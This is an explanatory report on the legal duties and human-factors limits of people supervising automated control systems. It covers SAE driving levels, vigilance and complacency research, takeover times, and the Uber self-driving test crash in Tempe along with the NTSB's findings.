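# Human oversight and compliance duties when automation takes over safety-relevant control tasks

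## Control, supervision and legal responsibility: the basic terms

In human oversight of automation, a machine carries out a control task, such as steering a car, dosing insulin or regulating a chemical reactor, while a person watches it and steps in if it fails. Aircraft and process plants have worked this way for decades, and the practice has since spread to private cars and hospitals. Psychologists and engineers study how well people can monitor machines. Courts, legislatures and regulators have to decide what legal duties the person watching, the employer and the manufacturer each have.

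In November 2026 Mercedes-Benz announced a motorway system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, where conditions allow, and can start a lane change itself to overtake a slower vehicle. Drivers must always be ready to take over (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*). The system is an automated controller, meaning that it carries out a control task without a person making each decision. The driver is the supervisor, whose job is to watch the controller, notice failures and step in. A driver who is at work, such as one delivering parcels, also has an employer or operating company, which picks the vehicle, trains the driver and sets the hours. The manufacturer designed the system and chose the roads, speeds and weather in which it should work, which engineers call its "operational design domain". A regulator decides whether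 the model may go on the road. After a crash, the driver, employer, manufacturer and regulator can each blame one of the others.

### Which tasks move to the machine

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) divides a highly automated driving system into four components. Sensing gathers data from cameras, radar, lidar and digital maps. Understanding turns the data into a picture of where the car is, what else is on the road and where it is heading. Decision picks a driving strategy, and action carries it out through the brakes, engine and steering.

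A fifth task, fallback, arises only when something has gone wrong or the car is about to leave its operating conditions. A person or a machine must then keep driving or bring the car to a stable stop. A machine that drives well may still be unable to do this. For example, a system built for motorway traffic jams may reach a crash scene that it cannot steer around.

The tasks left to people are monitoring the machine, taking over from it, maintaining it and authorising its use. Maintenance and authorisation remain even when the machine needs no supervisor. For example, someone still has to check that a driverless shuttle is fit to run and decide to switch it on.

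### The SAE driving levels

The usual vocabulary for dividing driving tasks between a person and an automated system comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. It sorts driving features into six levels according to which tasks the person and the system each perform while the feature is on.

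| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | Person, when alerted | Limited |
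| 4 | High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A Level 2 system steers and brakes but can recognise only some of the events on the road, so the driver has to watch for the others and correct the system without being prompted. A Level 3 system watches the road itself, so the person in the driver's seat may look away and need only respond to a takeover request (a signal to resume control within a set time) or to an obvious breakdown such as a burst tyre. SAE International calls this readiness to respond "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring by noting that a person who hears a telephone ring was not necessarily monitoring the telephone.

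A Level 3 system still depends on a person to take over when requested. It keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, but if nobody responds, the car may simply stop in its lane. The person can fall asleep and rely on the system to reach a safe stop only at Level 4.

A Level 2 system can do far more of the driving than a Level 3 system and still require more attention from the driver, as two Mercedes-Benz systems show. German authorities approved the company's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, at the end of 2021. It worked at up to 64 km/h on congested stretches of motorway, by day, in good weather and where detailed maps existed. Drivers could watch videos while it was operating, and Mercedes-Benz took full responsibility for accidents, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Few customers used Drive Pilot much, and Mercedes-Benz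 left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026. Its successor is a Level 2 system that covers whole journeys, including junctions and traffic lights. The driver must watch the road throughout and, according to 凤凰网, is again responsible for accidents.

The wider industry is also concentrating on "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3 performance, according to Huang (2026) in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*. SAE International rejects such in-between labels because they make it unclear who is supposed to do what.

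Two features of the taxonomy matter in court. First, the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intended the feature to do, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests could establish the level conclusively. Second, the roles describe what people are supposed to do, whether or not they do it, so a Level 3 user who has dozed off is still the fallback user, and a driver who stops watching is still the driver. SAE International describes its levels as "technical rather than legal", so a judge or jury can still allocate responsibility differently.

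### The same division in a clinic and a control room

An automated insulin system has the same parts as the car. A sensor reads the patient's glucose, software picks a dose and a pump delivers it, while the patient watches for alarms and a clinician has authorised the treatment. Breast screening is usually less automated. Software scans the mammogram and flags likely abnormalities, and a radiologist then reviews the image and the patient's history and decides on follow-up tests.

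Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a useful way to tell these arrangements apart. If the process cannot produce a result without the person, the person is a gate. If it runs by default and the person can only interrupt or change it, the person is a switch. A radiologist whose decision the clinic needs before it recalls a patient is a gate, and a patient wearing an automatic pump is a switch. One car can contain several arrangements. It may ask the driver to confirm each lane change, choose its own route unless the driver objects, and brake in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene. A gate requires some human action each time, though the action can be a reflex. With a switch, nobody can tell whether the supervisor is paying attention until something fails.

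In control rooms, control mostly switches between automation and human operators. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes process plants in which normal running and shut-down may be automatic while operators handle start-up and abnormal conditions by hand. The time available to take over differs greatly from that in a car. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, drew on accidents, interviews and earlier research in oil and gas, transport and other industries, and observe that people in a crisis can need ten minutes to see what is happening, understand it and act correctly. This figure is not a measured average, but it is reason for concern if a plant gives its operators only two minutes.

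### Kinds of legal responsibility

Criminal liability means that the state can punish a person or company for an offence. In common-law countries a prosecutor must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and serious offences usually require a blameworthy state of mind, such as recklessness or a gross lack of care. A driver who watches a video while a Level 2 system steers into a pedestrian is comparatively easy to prosecute, because the evidence concerns one person at one moment. Design failings tend to involve many engineers and managers over several years, so it is harder to prove that any of them, or the company, had a blameworthy state of mind.

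Negligence is the ordinary civil claim for carelessness. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and so caused the damage. A driver can be negligent by looking away, an employer by scheduling someone to watch a screen alone for ten hours, and a manufacturer by testing a product badly. Employers are generally also liable for their employees' carelessness at work, even when the employer made no mistake. When several parties are at fault, many courts divide the damages according to each party's percentage of fault, a rule called comparative fault.

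In product liability law, which concerns the thing sold, a design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes it legally unreasonably dangerous. Many American courts look for a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, while others ask what an ordinary consumer would have expected. For automated steering, the alternative might be a camera that checks the driver's eyes, or a lock that keeps the system off on unsuitable roads. Under SAE International's definitions, Level 3 and 4 features enforce their own operating limits, but Level 2 features need not, so a system without such a lock can be correctly labeled Level 2 and still have a design defect. Failure to warn is a separate claim that the manufacturer did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. A clear warning in the manual does not always excuse a design that makes users likely to ignore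 it.

Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. In Germany the keeper of a car is generally liable for injuries that arise from its operation, even if nobody drove badly. European product liability is similar. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Victims get paid sooner, and insurers can dispute afterwards who should bear the cost.

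Regulatory duties, including testing, approval, record-keeping, training and reporting, apply before any accident, and an authority can fine a company or withdraw its product even if nobody has been hurt. China released a mandatory national safety standard for autonomous driving systems in August 2026, as reported in China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). EU law on artificial intelligence sets separate duties for the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally.

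A person can be required to compensate victims without deserving moral blame for the harm. Burton and colleagues use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a person played some part in causing harm but lacked the kind of control that would make moral blame fair. A "liability gap" is the risk that victims bear the loss because the system is too complex or too independent for anyone to be made to pay. Naming a supervisor may close the liability gap, especially if the supervisor is insured, but it does not close the responsibility gap if that person had no real chance of preventing the harm.

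### The duty to watch and the ability to watch

A contract, manual or statute can easily create a duty to watch, but the ability to watch depends on attention, skill, information, time and the authority to intervene. The employer or the manufacturer controls most of these.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Each part can fail separately. A driver may watch the road and still misjudge what the car is about to do. An operator may see that a decision is wrong but lack the time or a usable control to stop it. Operators may also lack the authority to intervene. The EDPS notes that they may hesitate to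 override a machine for fear of the consequences if it later proves right.

Baum and Laux likewise argue, about their gates and switches, that putting a person in the right place is usually necessary for oversight but never sufficient. Johnsen and Park go further and prefer the term "meaningful human control", which covers the design of the equipment and the organisation around the operator as well as the operator's vigilance. Their term is more useful for locating the causes of failure, but it is harder to turn into a duty that a court could enforce against a particular party, because it describes a property of the whole system.

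### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, and then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly monitoring the automation and taking over from it. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, summarise her sense of "irony" as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

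Operators need practice to take over control, and automation removes that practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when they have to take over. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has had no such preparation, and the automatic controls may have hidden the problem by compensating for it until it was beyond control.

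Citing laboratory work by Norman Mackworth from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Later experiments have measured this limit in more detail. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when they fail. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when a computer has the job because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can. Even an attentive operator cannot check such a computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

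Bainbridge's short paper draws on other people's studies, mostly of process control and flight decks, and reports no new experiment. It does not conclude that operators should be removed. Bainbridge recommended automatic shut-down where stopping is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, she proposed regular hands-on control or simulator practice. The best automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore require the greatest investment in operator training.

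## What experiments show about people who supervise automation

Supervisors of automation fail in at least three ways. A person who watches for rare signals detects fewer of them as time goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A person with other work to do checks a machine less once it has worked reliably, which they call automation complacency. A driver who has stopped driving needs time to resume control, even after a clear alarm. These failures need different remedies, since a rest break can restore a tired watcher's performance but doesn't help a driver who has three seconds to take the wheel.

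### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airmen used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The longer they watched, the more signals they missed, even though they were well trained and highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on alertness in tank crews and similar teams.

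In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes Mackworth's "Clock Test". A pointer moved around a plain white surface one step each second, and 12 times in 20 minutes it skipped a step. Participants had to report each skip. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break in between. Detection dropped after the first half hour and stayed low, but the people who took the break recovered completely.

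The drop was moderate. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10% after half an hour, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. In later experiments, at least half of the final loss occurred within the first 15 minutes. A supervisor may also miss many signals even when fresh. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the field's first 75 years by two psychologists at Dalhousie University, reproduces results from three laboratories in which people detected roughly 67% to 85% of signals at the start. In two of the three, the figure ended only slightly above 50%.

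Later research has confirmed the decline many times but revised the explanation. Since the 1960s, psychologists have used signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a signal. Observers may become less sensitive, meaning less able to tell a signal from the background, or more cautious, so they need stronger evidence before reporting one. In studies published in 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to caution, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity.

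A third possibility is lapses, short periods when people stop taking in the display because they look away, daydream or doze. In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found evidence for all three causes in one experiment. Another team applied the same method to a larger set of data and found evidence for lapses instead of lost sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that lapses, or a very low rate of false alarms, can make sensitivity appear to fall when it has not. The review does not rule out a real loss in some tasks, especially those with fast or hard-to-see signals.

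The difference between excessive caution and a lapse of attention matters when designing warnings or writing instructions. A different incentive might influence a supervisor who has become too cautious, but during a lapse the supervisor is not weighing the evidence at all. Mackworth told some participants to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone. Shalev reports that the briefing did not affect their performance.

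On some tasks, people's ability to detect signals declines little or not at all. In experiments by Jack Adams and colleagues, people watched complex displays with 6 to 36 possible signal sources, and their performance held up over several hours, though they missed some signals throughout. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider found that detection stayed stable after several hundred practice trials had made it automatic. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge took from Mackworth is therefore common in monotonous tasks but does not apply to all monitoring.

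### Why a supervisor of reliable automation learns not to look

Mackworth's participants had a signal to detect every 100 seconds on average. Good automation fails much less often. Suppose a car's automation handles one situation a minute that it could get wrong, and gets one in 10,000 of them wrong. A driver who uses the system for an hour a day would see a failure about once every 167 days.

If the driver starts checking only half of these situations, the chance of missing a failure over the next 1,000 of them (about 17 days) is only about 5%. In the other 95% of cases, the driver saves a great deal of effort with no visible harm. The driver learns from experience that checking is unnecessary, which is nearly always true for any given fortnight.

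Looking is also not enough, because early signs of failure are often ambiguous. A car that drifts towards the edge of its lane may be about to correct itself. Signal detection theory gives the best threshold for intervening. The supervisor should act only if what they see is at least β times as likely in a failure as in normal operation, where

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a needless intervention ÷ cost of a missed failure)

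and p is the share of events that are failures. Assume that the two errors cost the same, and that failures look quite different from normal events, with an average gap of three standard deviations between them. If one event in ten is a failure, a supervisor who follows the rule will catch about 78% of failures. If one event in 10,000 is a failure, the same supervisor with the same eyesight will catch about 6%.

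A missed failure in a car can do far more harm than a needless tap on the brake. If it does 10,000 times as much, a supervisor who follows the rule will intervene much more readily and catch about 93% of failures. But they will also intervene needlessly in about 7% of normal events, or about 670 times for every real failure. Few drivers would put up with that, and those who did would get little use from the automation.

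Real observers move in the same direction, although they do not calculate β. *The vigilance decrement* describes the psychologist Angus Craig's analysis of 30 published studies, in which he found that people tend to overestimate at first how often signals occur. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer signals and so detect fewer. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who had practised with rare signals later performed worse than people who had practised with common ones, however frequent the signals were in the later test.

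This makes inattention harder to judge legally. A driver who gradually watches the road less may be responding sensibly to months of evidence that the system is reliable, and a manufacturer can predict that response before it sells the car.

### Automation complacency

People can miss failures because of how the automation has behaved, as well as because watching it is long and dull. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence of this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

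For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine had changing reliability.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, however, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on other tasks competing for attention, and people gave more effort to the tasks that visibly needed it. This differs from the vigilance decrement, which appears even when a person has nothing else to do.

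This result affects what an employer can reasonably ask of its safety drivers. Giving them a second task, such as logging events on a tablet, creates the conditions in which Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency. A private driver who uses a phone creates the same conditions. "Complacency" may be an unfair word, since it suggests a character flaw. When people have three jobs to do, it is often sensible for them to pay less attention to the one a machine handles steadily, as long as the machine keeps working.

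The experiment has limits as evidence about cars. Participants had to catch malfunctions on a computer simulation, and nobody would be hurt if they missed one. The experiment also lasted two hours in total, whereas a commuter may use the same system for years. Longer use could make people check even less, or it could teach them which situations their car handles badly.

### How long drivers need to take over

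Researchers usually study takeovers in cars by putting a driver in a simulator, letting the automation drive and then issuing a takeover request. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the mean takeover times from 129 studies of automation at SAE Level 2 or above. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They responded later if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task, such as reading. A sound or vibration produced faster responses than a visual message alone or no request. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

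At 110 km/h a car travels 30.6 metres every second. A driver who needs four seconds to take over covers 122 metres before braking. Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes another 67 metres, so the car stops after 189 metres. If the driver needs eight seconds, the total is 311 metres. If the system first detected a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead and handed over immediately, the four-second driver would stop about 11 metres short of it, while the eight-second driver would hit it before braking.

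Average takeover times can be misleading. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the 129 studies supplied means, so some individuals may have taken much longer, and that the people who crash are the outliers. The meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, found that the spread rises with the mean, which it calls "predictive of variability". Conditions that slow the average driver, such as a phone in the hand, therefore tend to slow some drivers much more. A regulator who sets a time limit needs to know how long the slowest drivers take as well as the average.

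Speed is also a poor measure of how well someone takes over. A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still swerve into the next lane. Drivers who have more time before a hazard generally respond more slowly but take over better, presumably because they use the time to look around. A manufacturer could therefore report short takeover times because its system warns drivers late.

A Level 2 car may not issue a takeover request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of everyday driving, notes that drivers start many Level 2 interventions themselves. With no request to measure from, the researchers timed each driver's first action relative to the system's logged disengagement. This helps describe what drivers do, but it does not measure how long they needed to notice the danger. Records of takeovers also omit failures that the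 driver never noticed. Simulator studies start timing when an alarm sounds, but a Level 2 driver who gets no alarm must first realise that something is wrong.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Findings on vigilance, complacency and slow takeovers all suggest that the more work a system does, the less able people will be to cope without it. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested this in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more at a given stage of a task, or if it covers later stages, for example by choosing an action as well as analysing the situation.

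In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call their finding the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. More automation went with better performance and lower workload while everything worked, but also with poorer awareness of what was going on and worse performance when the automation failed.

The 2014 analysis measured these relationships with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. Degree of automation had an average correlation of +0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after people had to resume the task by hand. These correlations measure how consistently performance rose or fell as automation increased, not how much it changed.

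The trade-off was strongest when a system went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Across six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with routine performance was +0.68. The correlation with manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments measured this, so the figure is weak evidence on its own. A plausible explanation is that people who only watch the system do not have to keep track of the situation as they would if they still chose each action.

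Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operating crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with different amounts of computer support. More automation did not harm their performance when something failed, and their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

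Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim, which was about what happens when the computer support itself fails. In the experiment, a plant valve failed to close while the support kept working, and they argued that good support would be expected to help crews handle such a fault. They also objected that the awareness questions were about which plant readings mattered, rather than what the readings currently were. Each condition had only eight crews, which may have been too few to reveal a difference, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less in touch with what was happening.

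The objection about the valve is the most persuasive. But the nuclear study shows that automation can help experts handle an emergency when the automation works properly, and plants need to plan for such emergencies too. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect on experienced operators in complex workplaces is an open question. A court or regulator should ask whether anyone has tested the crew with an added function broken, rather than assume that every added function makes a trained crew less safe.

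### Attention in partly automated cars

Evidence about drivers is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) carried out a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies had disagreed. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found roughly the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often while the system was on.

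Part of the disagreement may come from how long drivers had used the system. In a single session, the car is new, and drivers know that researchers are watching and have had little time to develop trust. Someone who has driven for two months without a failure has much more reason to pick up a phone. The complacency experiment found an effect after about 20 minutes, which a commuter could reach on the first morning. Field studies that follow the same drivers over weeks are therefore more informative about ordinary use than single sessions, provided they record where drivers look and what they do with their hands as well as when they take over.

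Many cars use reminders to prevent inattention. In an early test of this idea, some participants in Mackworth's clock experiment also had to listen for a telephone call, and after an hour a single message encouraged them to try harder. Shalev reports that their performance rose sharply when the message came, but having to wait for the call had made them worse at watching the clock overall. One call in two hours also cannot show whether a chime every few minutes would still work after a month.

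Drivers will probably adapt to the reminder differently depending on what it measures. A steering-wheel torque sensor detects force on the wheel, which a driver can supply with a regular nudge while reading a message. The driver may then become very good at answering reminders without watching the road any more than before. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes makes this harder, since the driver has to look up.

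A driver-monitoring camera mostly detects where the driver is looking. Vigilance researchers have long distinguished between turning away from a display and looking at it while thinking about something else. A camera can catch a driver who looks down for four seconds, but it will have more trouble detecting one whose mind wanders while watching the motorway. Camera monitoring is still a clear improvement on steering-wheel torque sensing for the common case of a driver with a phone, but an "attentive" reading does not show that the driver would notice a failure.

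### Practice, breaks and shared control

Practice with failures has better experimental support. In the takeover meta-analysis, drivers responded sooner if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. People who practise detecting frequent signals also keep some of the benefit when signals become rare. An employer could insert simulated failures into training, or even into a shift where this is safe, and tell supervisors afterwards which ones they missed. Mackworth found that such feedback could reduce or remove the vigilance decrement. Private car owners have no employer to arrange this, and surprise failures on a public road would be dangerous.

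Breaks are simple and worked in Mackworth's experiment, but a half-hour break after every half hour of watching would double the number of people a control room needs. Rotating staff between monitoring and other work might bring some of the same benefit more cheaply. A driver supervising an automated car can take a break from supervising only by driving by hand or stopping.

Another approach keeps the driver steering all the time. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of sharing the steering in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel, and the driver continuously corrected the car's path. In traded control, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough on the wheel, then gave up control completely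 and resumed steering after the driver let go.

Twenty-four people overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h on a two-way country road. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected the motorcycle, and would have hit it if the driver had not intervened. The car's speed was fixed, so drivers could avoid the collision only by steering.

Drivers felt that the car understood them less when its steering forces conflicted more with theirs. They commented that resistance from the wheel reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance in the direction they wanted to go improved it. Shared control may therefore keep drivers active but make it harder for them to override a mistake, which is a serious drawback in a system meant to help a person correct the machine.

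George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from one university's students and researchers. They also knew that the system might fail, and it failed on every automated run. The experiment is some evidence of how drivers correct a failure they expect, but very little evidence of whether they would notice one after six months without a failure.

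### How responsible supervisors feel

A supervisor can have full legal responsibility and still feel that the machine made the decision. According to George and colleagues, earlier studies found that people's sense of having caused an action tends to weaken as automation increases, and that people who feel they did not cause something are less likely to accept moral responsibility for it.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested what happens when software limits a supervisor's choices. They analysed the responses of 274 people who watched videos from a simulated delivery drone. Each person faced ten critical situations, such as bad weather. A sound signalled each problem, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

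An AI support system greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. The correct action was available in each of the first nine situations. In the last one, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a bad outcome before answering questions about responsibility.

People who had only one action available made faster, more accurate decisions. They also felt less responsible for the crash than any other group, and felt they had known less and contributed less to causing it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because refusing could not solve the drone's problem.

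The people in this study were online volunteers with no real drone at risk, and they judged their own moral responsibility rather than anyone's legal liability. A professional operator might feel more responsible because of training or fear of being fired. Two options were enough to preserve a sense of responsibility in the study, but Faas and colleagues warn that designers could add a useless second option just to make the supervisor seem to have a choice.

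Accuracy improved only when the software left people with no real choice. The human then contributed little beyond pressing a button, and Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require human oversight in such cases. If it does, they argue, operators need to know in advance where their responsibility ends, so that they are not blamed for the software's decisions.

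## The Uber test car in Tempe: a safety driver is prosecuted

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. She became the only person to face a criminal charge over the death, although Uber had designed the software and decided how many people to put in the car and how closely to check on them.

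### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor data and cameras. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit. The road was dry and had working street lights. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

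| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | – | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Radar detected Herzberg |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Nowhere or along the next lane | |
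| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Steering around her was no longer possible; software held back braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Alert sounded; software planned a gradual slowdown |
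| 0.02 | – | – | Vasquez took the wheel at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The radar detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It treated a vehicle or bicycle in a lane as likely to continue along that lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only while it classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Each time her classification changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object with no known movement even though she was walking steadily across the road.

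Uber knew that people crossed roads like this and trained its safety drivers to look out for them. Drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the driver when the delay began.

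If the car could still avoid a crash after that second, it would brake up to its limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The software's limits on braking mattered as well as the delay. It could increase braking by only 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. When it recognised the emergency, the car was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg and only 1.2 seconds from hitting her. Police found that the car itself could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. If the brakes had engaged 0.3 seconds after the software recognised the emergency and then worked at full strength, the car would have hit her at about 31 km/h instead of 63.

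The alert came when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg, too late for anyone to take over. The design therefore depended on Vasquez noticing the danger unprompted.

The Volvo also had collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test centre repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the Volvo system either prevented the collision or slowed the car substantially.

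### What Vasquez was doing

Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

Vasquez told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log recorded no activity near the time of the crash. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

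The video shows her putting a phone in the console before the trip, which supports the NTSB's account, but the phone was out of the camera's view while she was driving. If she was reading work messages, Uber would bear more of the blame for distracting her, but she was not watching the road in either case.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. In a test four days later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The officer was driving at only 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for, so the distance is a poor guide to what a driver would see in ordinary conditions. But the NTSB found that nothing had blocked Vasquez's view.

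### Uber's decisions and the NTSB's findings

When Vasquez started training, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record the car's behaviour on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the recording easier and that the change let it run more cars. Employees quoted in Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) recalled pressure to "crush miles", and some had heard that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs further. Uber denied that cost was a factor. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people per car.

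The second person could have spotted a hazard or told a colleague to put a phone away. Two former operators whom Uber had fired for using their phones told Wired that they would not have used them with someone else in the car.

Uber had already installed cameras that it could have used to check on lone operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban and fired nine of them. Because checks were so rare, the true number of violators was probably higher. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times, and Uber had given her a performance award.

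Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Wired reports that five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and lawyers to complain about poorly trained drivers and frequent damage to cars. He urged them to put a second operator back in the cars.

The NTSB identified the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone was distracting her. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

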